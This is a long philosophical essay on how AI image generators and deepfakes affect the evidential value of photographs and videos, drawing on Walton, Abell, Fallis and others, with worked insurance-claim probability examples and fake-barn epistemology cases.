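# How Generated Imagery That Looks Like Recording Changes What Pictures Can Prove

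## What makes a photograph evidence, and what a generated picture lacks

Photography makes pictures by registering light from a scene on a sensitive surface, once film and now nearly always an electronic sensor. Courts, newspapers and scientists accept photographs and videos as evidence of what happened, and they seldom give a drawing the same weight. The usual explanation is that a camera registers whatever is in front of it, regardless of what the photographer believes. In the 2020s companies released image and video generators, software whose output looks like photography but is made without a camera. This reopened an old question about the evidential status of pictures, meaning how much a picture of a given kind entitles a viewer to believe what it shows.

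Two pictures each show a red delivery van standing across the kerb outside a bakery, with a bent bicycle under its front wheel and a few people looking on from the pavement. A passer-by took one with a phone at ten past nine on a Tuesday morning. Someone who has never visited the town made the other by typing a sentence into an image generator. On a screen the two look equally like photographs. The passer-by's picture is a recording, meaning a picture, video or sound file from a device that registered the event it shows. The other is a generated recording, which looks like a recording but registered no event. Everyday language has no settled names for the two kinds yet; PetaPixel's *A Necessary Critique of Fontcuberta’s Algorithmic Photography* (2026) contrasts images from cameras with images that are only "apparently photographic".

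### How the two pictures come about

A camera's lens bends light so that rays from one point in the scene land on one small patch of the sensor. The sensor is a grid of millions of light-sensitive cells. During the exposure, each cell builds up an electric charge in proportion to the light that reaches it, and a circuit converts the charge to a number. A cell registers only brightness, so manufacturers usually cover the grid with a mosaic of red, green and blue filters, and software estimates the two missing colours at each cell from its neighbours. More software then balances the colours, reduces random speckle, sharpens edges and compresses the file.

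So even a plain digital photograph contains some estimation, but its pixel values still come from light from the street. In *Generative AI and photographic transparency*, the philosopher P.D. Magnus (2023) quotes Vivian Mizrahi, who writes that the pixels are "individually correlated to properties of the light rays selected by the lens".

An image generator starts somewhere else. Most current ones are diffusion models, according to Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is No Longer Believing*, a review of generators and their use as false evidence. Jonathan Ho and colleagues introduced the standard version of the method in 2020. During training, a program takes a real picture and mixes random noise into it:

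x_t = √(ᾱ_t) · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

Here x₀ is the training picture as a list of pixel values, ε is random noise of the same size, and ᾱ_t is a number that falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as the step count t rises. At low t the picture has a faint speckle, and at the highest t only static remains. A neural network receives the noisy picture, the step count and a caption c, and puts out an estimate of the noise, ε_θ. The program then adjusts the network's internal weights θ so as to shrink the squared error

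‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, c)‖²

and repeats this over a vast collection of captioned pictures. A network that can estimate the noise well has, in effect, absorbed what pictures with a given caption tend to look like.

To produce a new picture, the program runs the process in reverse. It starts with pure static, has the network estimate the noise in it given the user's prompt, removes part of that noise, and repeats until a clean picture is left. Later researchers moved the procedure into a compressed representation, which takes less computation, and used language models to encode the prompt.

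The red van in the generated picture therefore comes from the prompt, which called for a van, the training pictures, which supplied the usual look of vans and kerbs, and the initial static, which determined everything else, so different static would have produced a different van. No step uses light from the street outside the bakery. Chuk (2024) says in *Ontologies of AI Photography* that a generated image shows patterns learned from a dataset, and that its link to the world is to the collective visual experience in that dataset and no longer to a specific moment.

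By late 2026, generated pictures that imitated photographs were very good and easy to control. According to the survey by Wu and colleagues, Google's Nano Banana Pro produces pictures at up to 4K resolution, accepts fourteen reference images, keeps five characters consistent across pictures and draws on Google Search for details. OpenAI's GPT Image 2.5 lets users correct a picture over several turns of conversation. Alibaba's Qwen-Image 2.1 has downloadable weights, so users can run it on a private machine, where no company moderates their requests.

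In the street example, a forger can therefore include the town's real street sign, repair a badly drawn bicycle wheel, and add two more views of the accident with the same van and onlookers. Wu and colleagues warn that agreement among pictures with common reference images gives only weak corroboration, although agreement among several photographs of an event used to be substantial evidence. How often people or software can still spot such pictures has to be measured, but the philosophical difficulty arises even if lookalikes fool ordinary viewers only some of the time.

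### Dependence that does not pass through belief

The best-known causal explanation of why photographs count for more than drawings comes from the philosopher Kendall Walton's *Transparent Pictures* (1984). Suppose an explorer returns from the jungle with pictures of a dinosaur. If they are sketches, Walton argues, "we rely on the picture maker's belief that there is a dinosaur", because an explorer who believed there was no dinosaur would not have sketched one. If they are photographs, the dinosaur would appear in them whatever the explorer believed, even if he had mistaken it for a fallen tree.

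The example involves two conditions. The first is counterfactual dependence, meaning that if the scene had been different, the picture would have looked different. Careful drawings can also meet this condition, since a good draughtsman who faces a different mountain draws a different mountain. The second is that the picture's dependence on the scene does not rely on the maker's beliefs. In a later paper, which Magnus quotes, Walton states this as a test: photographs depend on the objects in front of the camera even when the mental states of the photographer and everybody else are held fixed.

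If the van had been blue, the passer-by's phone would have produced a picture of a blue van, even if the passer-by was colour-blind or certain that the van was red. A witness who drew the scene from memory would have drawn a blue van only if they had noticed the colour, remembered it and wanted to get it right.

The condition about belief explains why the railway magnate Leland Stanford hired a photographer, Eadweard Muybridge, to find out whether a galloping horse ever has all its hooves off the ground. As Cavedon-Taylor (2021) points out in *Arrangement and Timing*, hiring a painter would have been circular, because a painter would have painted what he believed about hooves, and Stanford wanted to know whether such beliefs were true. The condition also explains why photobombs happen in photography but not in painting, since a stranger can turn up in a photograph without the photographer's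 knowledge.

Walton drew a much bolder conclusion, that photographs are "transparent". He argued that when we look at an old family photograph we see, "quite literally, our dead relatives themselves", as we see a distant ship through a telescope. Few philosophers have accepted this, and whether photographs are evidence does not depend on it. Rini (2020), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, acknowledges that Walton was not trying to make a point about knowledge, though many of the replies to him are mostly about knowledge.

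Mechanical causation is too common to explain by itself what makes a photograph evidence. Walton's *Looking Again through Photographs* reports Edwin Martin's objection that footprints and seismograph traces are also mechanical effects, as are photographs so badly exposed that nothing is visible in them. Nobody sees a foot through a footprint. The philosopher Catharine Abell, in *The Epistemic Value of Photographs*, adds the case of an automatic doodle of a crime scene, made while the doodler is thinking about other things. The doodler's beliefs don't guide the drawing, but it would still be of no use to a detective.

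Walton also required that a photograph preserve the visual similarities between things, a condition that critics mostly overlooked. He imagined a machine that detects light and prints a description of the scene in words. The printout depends on the scene and not on anyone's beliefs, yet reading it is plainly not seeing the scene. Walton explains the difference by the mistakes that readers and viewers tend to make. A reader easily confuses "house" with "horse" or "hearse", whereas someone looking at a house, or at a picture of one, may confuse it with a barn. This condition matters for image generators, which produce pictures from text.

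### Information, and knowing which pictures carry it

In *On The Epistemic Value of Photographs* (2004), Jonathan Cohen and Aaron Meskin try to keep what was right in Walton's account while dropping its claim that photographs are transparent. They begin with an objective notion of information. A thermometer carries information about the temperature of its room because a different temperature would have produced a different reading. It carries none about a second room that happens to be equally warm, because the reading would stay the same if that room cooled down. None of this depends on whether anyone believes the thermometer.

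Cohen and Meskin then distinguish information about how an object looks from information about where it is in relation to the viewer. Ordinary sight provides both, and so does a mirror, since the carnation's reflection moves when the carnation does. A photograph provides only the first. If someone carries a picture of their grandmother across the room, the picture stays the same while her direction and distance from them change. Cohen and Meskin therefore deny that anyone sees through photographs, which they call spatially agnostic informants. They attribute part of the value of photographs to this lack of location information, since people who are in no position to see a thing can still learn from a photograph how it looks.

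An accurate oil portrait may carry as much visual information as a snapshot, but people don't treat portraits as they treat photographs. Cohen and Meskin attribute the difference to viewers' background beliefs about each category of picture. Viewers usually categorise a photograph without thinking, and they believe that photographs carry visual information. They categorise an accurate portrait as a painting or a portrait, and they know that such pictures often flatter or invent. Because they can't tell whether a particular portrait is accurate, they give it less weight. Where a kind of drawing has a recognisable style and a good reputation, as ornithological illustrations do among birdwatchers, viewers trust it as they trust photographs.

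Cohen and Meskin accept that this makes the standing of photographs as evidence depend partly on history and psychology. In their account, a photograph must carry information, and viewers must be able to recognise it as belonging to a kind of picture that does. Generated pictures don't change the information a photograph carries, but they make it harder for viewers to recognise it as that kind of picture.

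Abell finds the account incomplete because people give more weight to photographs than to courtroom sketches, even though they recognise both kinds at a glance and believe that both carry information. She attributes the difference to reliability and richness. Starting from a possible world where a picture is accurate, she considers how different a world would have to be for the same picture to exist there and be inaccurate. The greater the difference, the more reliable the process that made the picture. Richness is the amount of information the picture carries in visible form. A portrait is rich about a woman's hair if moving a single hair would have changed the portrait, and poor if she would have had to be bald to change it.

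Drawings usually do badly on both counts. People who draw might intend to mislead, and those who try to be accurate often lack the skill. Anyone drawing also records the scene a little at a time while it changes. A camera records the whole scene more or less at once, and a photographer who wants to misrepresent its shapes needs a special lens or some other trick.

Abell's explanation of why cameras are reliable is the part of her account most relevant to generators. Walton had suggested that their reliability rests on the standardisation of photographic equipment. Abell replies that standard equipment would guarantee only uniform pictures, which could be uniformly wrong. Robert Hopkins had argued that photographs are necessarily accurate, because a camera's designer intends viewers to see in the picture whatever caused it. Abell answers that designers' intentions vary, and that the designer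 of a distorting lens intends distortion. In her view, the standard element is the function that most cameras perform, which is to produce an accurate picture of a given scene. She calls this a "purely contingent fact" and suggests that it may hold because manufacturers assumed that their customers generally valued accuracy. On that view, the trustworthiness of photographs depends on a long run of engineering decisions and on camera buyers' preferences, either of which could change.

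### Perception and testimony

Dan Cavedon-Taylor's *Photographically Based Knowledge* (2013) argues that photographs give perceptual knowledge, as looking does, while handmade pictures give testimonial knowledge, the kind one gets from another person's word. Testimony is an assertion offered as a reason to believe something, and its reliability depends on the honesty and competence of the person who makes it.

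Rini illustrates the contrast with Looty, a Pekingese that belonged to Queen Victoria. Friedrich Wilhelm Keyl painted the dog in 1861, and William Bambridge photographed her in 1865. Anyone who learns about Looty's coat from the painting relies on Keyl's skill and sincerity, just as if he had described her in a letter, while a viewer of the photograph relies on Bambridge for much less.

According to Cavedon-Taylor, viewers also believe what they see in a photograph by default, holding back only when they have a reason to doubt the photograph, while the conditions for rationally accepting another person's testimony are stricter. Rini gives an example from a Berlin museum, where Leo von Klenze's painting of a Greek temple in Sicily did not match her memory of the site. She looked up a photograph, which settled that her memory was right and that Klenze had painted the temple from an angle that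 does not exist.

*Photography and Its Epistemic Values*, Cohen and Meskin's reply to an earlier paper of his, disputes a related claim, that a photograph needs fewer things to go right than an accurate painting does. They list the shutter, the light-sensitive film, the developer, the stop bath, the fixer, the darkroom and the paper, and doubt that anyone knows how to count such conditions. They seem right about the counting, but the distinction between perception and testimony still holds, because it concerns what sort of thing has to go right. A photograph depends mostly on equipment, while an accurate painting depends mostly on a person's eye, memory and good faith.

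### A staged photograph

Suppose the passer-by is a film student, the van's driver is her friend, and the two of them bent the bicycle with a hammer. The phone works as before. Every detail of the picture still depends on what stood in front of the lens, so the picture satisfies every causal account.

Abell distinguishes a picture's internal object, which is what it depicts, from its external object, which is what caused the marks on its surface. In her example, moon-landing photographs shot in a Hollywood studio depict a moon landing, but a film set caused them. They would be reliable and rich evidence about the set, but no evidence that anyone had reached the moon.

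Cavedon-Taylor describes the photographer's part in this using a distinction from the philosopher Fred Dretske. He separates the structuring cause of a photograph, the scene before the camera, from its triggering cause, the press of the shutter. A street photographer normally supplies only the triggering cause, but someone who poses a portrait or bends a bicycle has also arranged the scene. The maker's intentions therefore influence a staged picture by shaping the scene before the camera records it.

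Staging is therefore not a defect specific to photographs. A pedestrian who walked past the film student's accident would have been fooled just as thoroughly. The photograph is still evidence of how the scene looked, with a red van across the kerb and a bent wheel. The conclusion that a van hit a cyclist has always needed other support, such as a witness or a hospital record.

### A phone picture that software has filled in

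Phones commonly process even an honest picture by merging several frames from a quick burst, brightening the shadows and sharpening the edges. These steps work on numbers recorded from the street, by rules that would have given a different result had the street been different. Abell's account of digital editing covers such steps. She separates systematic alteration, which changes shapes or colours across a picture while its features still depend on the scene, from pixel-by-pixel retouching, which breaks that dependence and leaves a picture that is no longer purely photographic. Systematic alteration can still mislead, and she holds that its spread has made digital photography less reliable.

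The hard case is software that adds detail the sensor never registered. Suppose the van's number plate was so far away that one character came out as a grey smear that could equally be an 8 or a B, and a network trained on other photographs replaces the smear with a crisp 8. If the character had been a B, the smear would have been the same and the picture would still show an 8. That character in the picture therefore does not depend counterfactually on the one on the plate, although the van's colour in the same picture still depends on the colour of the actual van.

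The picture meets Walton's condition about belief, since nobody had any belief about the plate, and fails his test only on dependence. The 8, however, fits neither of Cavedon-Taylor's categories well. It is not like something perceived, because the plate did not determine it, and it is not testimony, because no person asserted it.

Abell's account works best here, because she lets reliability and richness vary with the type of feature. Black-and-white film was always good evidence of shape and poor evidence of colour. On her account, the filled-in picture is likewise good evidence of the van's position and worthless as evidence of the plate. But anyone can see that a black-and-white photograph lacks colour, whereas the invented 8 is as sharp as everything around it. The picture therefore depicts more than it carries information about, and a viewer cannot tell which details are invented.

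The famous first image of a black hole has a similar structure. According to *Seeing Photographically* (McQuire et al., 2024), more than 200 astronomers collected signals for it over five days with eight radio telescopes. Algorithms filled the gaps probabilistically, and the team chose the resulting version, or set of versions, "that looks most reasonable". The astronomers explained their process on their website, so readers can discount the fine detail accordingly, whereas few people who receive a snapshot know how the phone has processed it.

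If manufacturers made cameras accurate because buyers wanted accuracy, as Abell remarked, then buyers who prefer a crisp plate to an accurate smear give them a reason to build less accurate ones. Phone pictures can still be useful evidence, and for most questions about the accident the smear would never matter. But asking whether a picture is a real photograph is sometimes too coarse, and it is more useful to ask whether the feature at issue would have looked different had the facts been different.

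### A generated picture

Magnus describes a generated picture that, by Walton's first two conditions, seems to belong with photographs and not with paintings. He gave a version of the image generator Stable Diffusion the prompt "Abraham Lincoln in a funny hat; portrait; historically accurate" and kept the first result, a recognisable Lincoln with something like a pom-pom on the back of his head. Lincoln's features in the picture did not come from the beliefs of Magnus or of the engineers, who had opinions about algorithms and datasets but no more influence on Lincoln's face than Magnus had. The picture also has some counterfactual dependence on Lincoln's real appearance. If he had lost his nose as a boy, the photographs of him would show it, the training data would contain those photographs, and the generated nose would probably look different.

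Magnus thinks this result is wrong, and he argues against it using Walton's neglected condition about mistakes. When he changed the prompt to "Ehbruham Lynkon", which sounds the same when read aloud, the generator produced a man who did not look much like Lincoln. A prompt that asks for an orange colour scheme may produce pictures of fruit. These errors depend on similarities between words. Spelling does not make a photograph of a president look like someone else, so generated pictures are less transparent than photographs, whatever one thinks of transparency.

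The argument works, but a simpler one is enough for most questions of evidence. The dependence Magnus found concerns Lincoln's general appearance, and it exists because people photographed him and stored the photographs under his name. Nothing Lincoln wore on any particular day affected the hat or its pom-pom. Pictures serve mainly as evidence of particular events, and the generated street is not evidence of any, because the same prompt and the same static would have given the same picture if the van had been blue that Tuesday or if there had been no van.

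If a red van did mount the kerb outside that bakery, the generated picture would be accurate by luck. It would still carry no information about the accident, just as Cohen and Meskin's thermometer carries none about the second room. In Abell's terms, the accident is not the picture's external object, and the picture's details, however many, are not about any particular thing.

The event in the picture does depend on the person at the keyboard. If that person had wanted a lorry and a pram, the picture would show those instead. As evidence of the main event, then, the generated picture is like the explorer's sketch, and deserves about as much belief as the person who presents it. Its details deserve less. An honest witness who sketches an accident puts in more or less only what she remembers, so she can vouch for the whole sketch. If she types out her memory and lets a generator illustrate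 it, she can vouch for the van and the bicycle, but nobody can vouch for the onlookers' coats or the cracks in the kerb. Those details came from the static and the training data, and they do a great deal to make the picture look like a recording.

Many pictures in circulation will combine photographed and generated parts. A user can upload a genuine photograph of the bakery and have the generator add the van. Magnus considers an older equivalent, a photograph of a hat pasted onto a photograph of Lincoln, and observes that each part keeps its connection to the object it shows, while the combination records nothing. The added van is a worse case because only the bakery has such a connection, and the accurate background makes the invented event more believable. Wu and colleagues make the same point about generators that fetch details by web search, which can place a real street sign in a picture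 of an incident that never happened.

### A genuine photograph among lookalikes

All of this separates the two street pictures only if the viewer knows which is which, and someone looking at two files on a screen usually does not. The passer-by's phone recorded light from a real van, and that remains true however many vans are generated. But a file that looks like a photograph is now less likely to be one, so the viewer has less reason to take it for one.

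Abell addressed a version of this problem in 2010, when the worry was retouching software. She argued that retouched pictures change the value viewers attribute to photographs, because viewers mistake the retouched pictures for photographs. In her view, the value photographs generally have stays the same, since retouched pictures are not purely photographic. The same reasoning applies to generated pictures, and it implies that the passer-by's photograph is as good as ever, though people may misjudge it.

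Magnus likewise separates two questions that he thinks Rini conflates: whether it is sensible to believe photographic-looking pictures by default, and whether a given picture has the causal nature of a photograph. Official blueprints could deserve belief by default if they were almost always right, but they would still be a draughtsman's work. Conversely, a viewer may have to take someone's word that a file is an unedited photograph. If it is, the viewer can see the colour of the van in it without taking anyone's word for the colour.

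Rini gives more weight to the viewer's position. If any apparent photograph could just as easily be a fabrication, learning from one depends on the honesty of whoever presents it, and she fears that recordings will become no better as evidence than testimony. She cites Barbara Savedoff's 2000 warning that faith in photography would weaken once photographs were "as commonly digitized and altered as not". Cavedon-Taylor instead thinks that viewers who no longer trust photographs by default would need positive reasons to think each one reliable, so their knowledge would come from inference rather than perception or testimony.

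In *Photography and Its Epistemic Values*, their reply to Cavedon-Taylor, Cohen and Meskin put the disagreement most plainly in an analogy, which they wrote with paintings in mind. Someone wants to know about a dog called Fido and may ask one informant one question. Some informants are recognisably honest, some are recognisable charlatans, and the rest are a mixed group in which the honest and the unreliable look the same. An honest informant in the mixed group knows as much about Fido as a recognisably honest one, but the questioner has no reason to believe her.

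Image generators make genuine photographs harder to tell from fabrications. Does a genuine photograph lose its status as evidence when lookalikes become common, even though its own causal history is unchanged? One can argue that a passer-by's photograph of a van has lost nothing, because its connection to the van made it evidence and that connection still holds. One can also argue that people must be able to use evidence, and that a recording nobody can tell from a fabrication has lost most of its value.

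## The view that fakes make every picture carry less information

The philosopher Don Fallis argues in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020) that videos, including genuine ones, now carry less information to their viewers than they used to. He thinks genuine recordings lose value as evidence as convincing fakes become more common. The paper is about deepfakes, which are recordings generated or altered with AI and passed off as genuine, but its argument also applies to still pictures. In an interview for Northeastern Global News' *How one philosopher is thinking about the problem of deepfakes*, Fallis said of photographs and videos that easy fakery "reduces the information flow that you can get through those sources".

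### Information as a change in probability

Fallis borrows his notion of information from Brian Skyrms, whose book *Signals* (2010) is about how animals and people come to share meaningful signals. For Skyrms, a signal carries information about a state of the world to the extent that receiving it changes the probability of that state. Diamantis, Sullivan and Alshanetsky (2026), in *Deepest Fakes*, an article on courtroom evidence, quote his summary: "The key to information is moving probabilities." If E is an event and V is the appearance of a video that shows it, the information V carries in favour of E is

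log₂ [ P(E | V) / P(E) ]

Here P(E) is the probability of the event before anyone sees a video, and P(E | V) is its probability afterwards. The logarithm expresses the result in bits. A video that doubles the event's probability carries one bit, and one that leaves it unchanged carries none.

Fallis uses a slightly different measure, the likelihood ratio P(V | E) / P(V | not-E), which is how many times more probable the video is if the event happened than if it did not. For a given starting probability, the two measures rise and fall together. Generators have little effect on the numerator, since people with phones were already filming real events. They raise the denominator, the false positive rate, because anyone can now make a video of an event that never happened. The ratio therefore falls for every video that a viewer cannot tell from a fake, including genuine recordings.

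Harris (2022) explains the idea in *Real Fakes* using Fallis's own comparison with snakes. Coral snakes are venomous and brightly banded, and some king snakes have very similar bands but no venom. Where only coral snakes live, the bands are an excellent warning. Once these king snakes move in, the bands are a poorer warning even on a coral snake, although coral snakes haven't changed. An expert who can tell the species apart loses no information, and Fallis likewise holds that the loss from fake videos depends on how well a viewer can tell them from genuine ones.

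Cohen and Meskin's thermometer carries information because it is connected to a particular room. In Fallis's argument, the signal is whatever the viewer can recognise, roughly "a video that looks like this", and nobody can recognise a video's causal history by looking at it. So the disagreement over the passer-by's photograph of the van is partly about whether the signal to assess is the photograph's dependence on the van or the appearance it shares with generated pictures.

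### An insurer and a thousand claims

Suppose an insurer handles claims that a delivery van mounted a kerb and crushed a bicycle, and that one in ten of these claims is true. If the accident happened, the insurer receives a video of it with probability 0.8, thanks to phones and doorbell cameras. If it did not happen, the insurer still receives a matching video with probability 0.008, because a few claimants stage the scene or send footage of another accident. All figures in this example are illustrative.

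The likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.008 = 100. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the accident happened, given a video, is

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.008) ≈ 0.92

and the video carries log₂(0.92 / 0.1), or about 3.2 bits. Out of a thousand claims, 80 are true and come with a genuine video, and about 7 are false and come with a misleading one.

If cheap generation raises 0.008 to 0.08, the ratio drops to 10, the probability after seeing a video to about 0.53, and the information to about 2.4 bits. The same 80 genuine videos arrive, but with 72 misleading ones among them.

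The fall from 3.2 bits to 2.4 looks small because the formula counts only how much the video raises the probability of the event. Skyrms also measures all the information in a signal by averaging the changes for every possible state, weighted by each state's new probability. On that measure, the video's information falls from about 2.6 bits to 0.8, a loss of more than two-thirds. This fits the insurer's situation better, since a video that used to nearly settle a claim now makes the event only slightly more likely than not.

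On a street full of cameras, the fakes barely change what the insurer can learn from the absence of a video. Before fakes became easy to make, the absence lowered the probability that the accident happened from 0.1 to about 0.022, and now it lowers it to about 0.024.

### False beliefs, missed truths and lucky truths

Fallis says deepfakes can do harm by causing false beliefs, by keeping people from acquiring true ones, or by leaving them with true beliefs that lack justification. A clerk at the insurer who believes every video now accepts 72 false claims in a thousand, up from 7. If she instead believes no videos, she avoids those errors but misses the truth about 80 real accidents. As long as real and fake videos look alike, more caution gives her fewer false beliefs but also fewer true ones.

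The harm to justification is harder to notice because it involves no mistake. A clerk watches a genuine video and correctly believes it. According to Fallis, whom Harris quotes, such a viewer still "might not end up with knowledge", because their way of forming beliefs is not reliable enough. When this clerk believes a video, she is now right about 53 times in a hundred, so she is lucky when her belief is true.

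### A reply from animal signals

Paloma Atencia-Linares and Marc Artiga (2022), in *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, accept that fakes reduce the information photographs and videos carry, but deny that this is a serious threat. Animals keep using many signals that mimics copy, and biologists have several explanations for why most of these signals stay honest. Sender and receiver may want the same outcome, as when a hungry nestling begs from its parent. A signal may be physically hard to fake. Funnel-web spiders compete for a web by vibrating it, and because the vibration depends on the spider's weight, a light spider can do little to seem heavy. Faking may also burden an animal more than honest signaling does, as a peacock's tail burdens a weak bird more than a strong one. And other animals may punish cheats, as rhesus monkeys do when they harass a companion that finds food without calling.

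Atencia-Linares and Artiga find all of these in photography. People who share family albums and people who look at them both want accurate pictures. Polaroids, and automatic cameras generally, leave little room for tampering. News organisations and scientific publications punish manipulation. Above all, a convincing fake took much more effort than an honest snapshot. In 2022 a good deepfake still required a graphics processor, skill in editing and dubbing, considerable time and a lot of high-quality footage.

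Generators have since removed most of that last protection, because typing a sentence takes about as much work as taking a photo with a phone. Atencia-Linares and Artiga conceded that photography could stop being an effective signal if honest and dishonest pictures became equally easy to make. The physical obstacles have weakened too, since viewers usually see a file rather than a Polaroid, and the workings of a camera restrict only people who use one. Common interest still protects family albums, but not pictures used in a dispute, where the two sides want the viewer to believe different things. Diamantis and colleagues therefore expect fakes to be more concentrated in courtrooms than elsewhere. People who fake pictures can still be punished if someone catches them.

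Another of their arguments doesn't require fakes to be rare. A bee does well to keep visiting flowers even if most of them are mimics without pollen, provided that an empty flower costs it little. In the same way, if nearly all fakes were harmless videos of cats, people would do well to go on believing videos even if the fakes outnumbered the genuine ones. Let p be the probability that a video is genuine, B the benefit of believing a genuine one and C the cost of believing a fake. Believing pays on average when

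p × B > (1 − p) × C

At p = 0.92, the insurer should believe videos unless believing a fake does more than about eleven times as much harm as believing a genuine one does good. At p = 0.53, the limit is about 1.1 times. The argument therefore works for cat videos but much less well where a mistake does serious harm, which is where people most often want evidence. Atencia-Linares and Artiga acknowledge that they are using "reliable" in a broader sense. A picture can be reliable in that sense, and worth believing as a policy, while giving the viewer little reason to think the event took place.

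They also point out that fakes depend on people or animals trusting the honest signals they imitate. If harmless mimics became too common, predators would stop avoiding banded snakes and the bands would protect no snake, so evolution tends to produce a stable mixture of honest and fake signals. Real recordings and deepfakes will probably reach a stable mixture too, but the proportions depend on what a fake costs to make. If it costs almost nothing, a forger can profit even when very few viewers believe the result, so the mixture could stabilize at a point where recordings have little credibility.

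Their fairest complaint is that Fallis shows the direction of the change but not its size. Information declines in every future they consider, but only the future where fakes are both plentiful and harmful to believe is dangerous. The change may be smaller than the technology suggests. Harris, in *Why deepfakes pose less of a threat than many predict*, observes that most visual misinformation has used crude methods, such as slowed footage or a false context, and that viewers who trust the source often overlook obvious signs of tampering. Sorell (2022), in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, argues that a fake's believability depends on more than its technical quality. If crude fakes were already fooling people, the rate of false positives was never very low. A rise in that rate to 0.08 would halve the insurer's ratio if the rate started at 0.04, but would divide it by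 ten if the rate started at 0.008.

### Which videos the rate applies to

So far every video in the example has had the same chance of misleading, but an insurer would also consider where a video came from. Suppose the council runs a traffic camera on the street and sends its footage directly to the insurer. The camera catches fewer accidents than all the phones do, so footage of the accident arrives with probability 0.2 if the accident happened. It arrives with probability 0.002 if there was no accident, perhaps because someone at the council sent the wrong day's file. The ease of generating fakes has not changed either probability, so the likelihood ratio is still 100. The camera's poor coverage does not make its footage weaker evidence, because the strength of the evidence depends only on the ratio.

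All the new fakes are then among the remaining videos, the ones that claimants and strangers send in.

| Footage | Probability if the accident happened | Probability if it did not | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the accident, given the video | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All videos, before cheap generation | 0.8 | 0.008 | 100 | 0.92 | 3.2 bits |
| All videos, after | 0.8 | 0.08 | 10 | 0.53 | 2.4 bits |
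| Traffic camera, after | 0.2 | 0.002 | 100 | 0.92 | 3.2 bits |
| Everything else, after | 0.6 | 0.078 | 7.7 | 0.46 | 2.2 bits |

Fallis's conclusion is therefore too strong if it means every video. But videos outside the protected channel, such as phone footage from an unknown passer-by, have lost more information than the average for all videos, and in this example they include three-quarters of the genuine ones.

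Harris has argued since *Video on demand* (2021) that a video's power as evidence comes from its source as well as its content. Fallis partly agrees. Diamantis and colleagues quote his remark that "the evening news is subject to normative constraints", so viewers can still look for videos that carry a lot of information.

Source is only one way to sort videos, though. The video of the van also belongs with videos of road accidents, videos made on phones, and videos that someone stands to gain from, and each class may have its own rate of fakes. Philosophers call the choice among them the reference-class problem. Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. That is hard to do here, because the statistics leave out the fakes nobody has caught, which are the ones that matter most.

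How much a fake discredits other videos must depend partly on its subject matter. In *Real Fakes*, Harris notes that the vast majority of deepfakes at the time were pornographic, and that these seem to have little bearing on a video of a politician giving a speech. Similarly, lies about cars on a used-car lot don't discredit what people say about unrelated things. Harris asks which feature of fakes causes the damage, but doesn't try to state a general rule of relevance.

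One answer is the number of relevant fakes that exist. Harris objects with a story in which a genuine video of a politician using a slur is released just before an election. The politician's opponents had been about to fake the same scene, but dropped the plan when the real video came out. No relevant fake exists, yet viewers could easily have been fooled. Another answer is people's ability to make fakes. But people have always been able to lie, and film studios could fake footage long before deepfakes, yet people could still learn from testimony and video. Harris settles on the propensity of convincing, relevant fakes to exist, which depends on people's motives as well as their abilities. On this account, a video of a politician using a slur is more doubtful than one of the same politician uttering a platitude, even though both are equally easy to generate.

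This fits the likelihood ratio well. P(V | not-E) is the chance that a matching video would turn up if the event had not happened. Counting existing fakes is only a way to estimate that chance. Hardly anyone has a reason to fake a video of someone saying a platitude, so such a video can remain good evidence however capable generators become. A video supporting an insurance claim is different because the claimant has a financial reason to fake it.

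### What a viewer needs to know about a channel

The traffic camera's figures apply only to footage that came from that camera. Diamantis and colleagues describe a TikTok video that falsely shows a CNN anchor introducing a fake clip. Suppose forgers copy the look of the council's footage, including the time stamp, and these copies accompany 1.8 per cent of false claims. The insurer then receives footage that looks like the council's with probability 0.2 if the accident happened and 0.02 if it did not, so the ratio is back to 10. Harris's remedy is to go directly to the channel. For the insurer, that means asking the council for the file rather than asking the claimant for a second video, which the same forger could generate.

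Viewers can protect themselves from fakes by going to a news channel such as CNN. The channel can rely on what its own reporters film, but it has to judge a stranger's clip much as anyone else would.

The channel's own error rate must also have stayed low, and epistemologists disagree about whether the viewer must know that it has. Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if the process behind it usually leads to the truth, so for them it may be enough that the viewer habitually relies on channels that are in fact good. Evidentialists require the viewer to have evidence, such as the council's past record or its lack of any stake in the claim. On either view, a clerk who believes every video is no better justified when one happens to come from the traffic camera. Her habit covers the whole mixture of videos, so the error rate for that mixture applies to her. The camera's lower rate applies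 only if she would have doubted the same video from an unknown sender.

Diamantis and colleagues doubt that this approach can work in court, where the parties distrust each other and no channel has official standing. They add that as undetectable fakes spread, no normal setting will remain in which to judge how reliable videos are. This worry is well founded for a video from a party's own phone, but less so for the council's footage, because the council has no side in the dispute even when one party offers the footage as evidence.

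### A real barn among façades

A well-known case in epistemology suggests that nearby fakes can prevent knowledge even when what a person sees is genuine. In the case, which Alvin Goldman published in 1976 and credited to Carl Ginet, Henry is driving through countryside full of façades that look just like barns from the road. By chance he looks at the only real barn and correctly believes it is a barn. Most epistemologists say he does not know this. Cardiff University's *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Problems of Safe Belief* (2021) gives a common explanation, the safety principle, which says that a belief is knowledge only if it could not too easily have been false. Henry's belief fails this test because he could easily have looked at a façade and believed the same thing.

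Matthews (2023) gives a digital version of the fake barn case in *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos*. A radiologist called Derek is checking a batch of scans for lung cancer. A hacker has added fake tumours to all but one. Derek happens to pick that one and correctly concludes that the patient has no tumour, but Matthews holds that he does not know this.

Fallis's measure reveals a flaw in the example. The hacker only adds tumours, so unless the hacker chose scans according to who was ill, a clean scan is no more likely than before to belong to a patient with cancer, and Derek's evidence is as good as before. Like the insurer's missing video, a clean scan shows nothing the forger could have faked. The example works if the one genuine scan shows a tumour, because Derek would then have believed in a tumour whichever scan he picked, which puts him in Henry's position.

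Matthews considers a batch of videos with only one fake in it and compares two philosophers' accounts of whether a viewer can still gain knowledge from the genuine ones. For Duncan Pritchard, it depends on how little the world would have to change for the viewer's belief to be false, however improbable that change is. A given lottery ticket is very unlikely to win, for example, but little would have to change for it to do so. On this account, one good fake that the viewer could easily have come across is enough to prevent knowledge, and Matthews concludes that this leads to scepticism about online video in general. John Greco requires only that a person's ability succeed almost always in the relevant surroundings, so on his account it takes many fakes, not just one, to destroy knowledge.

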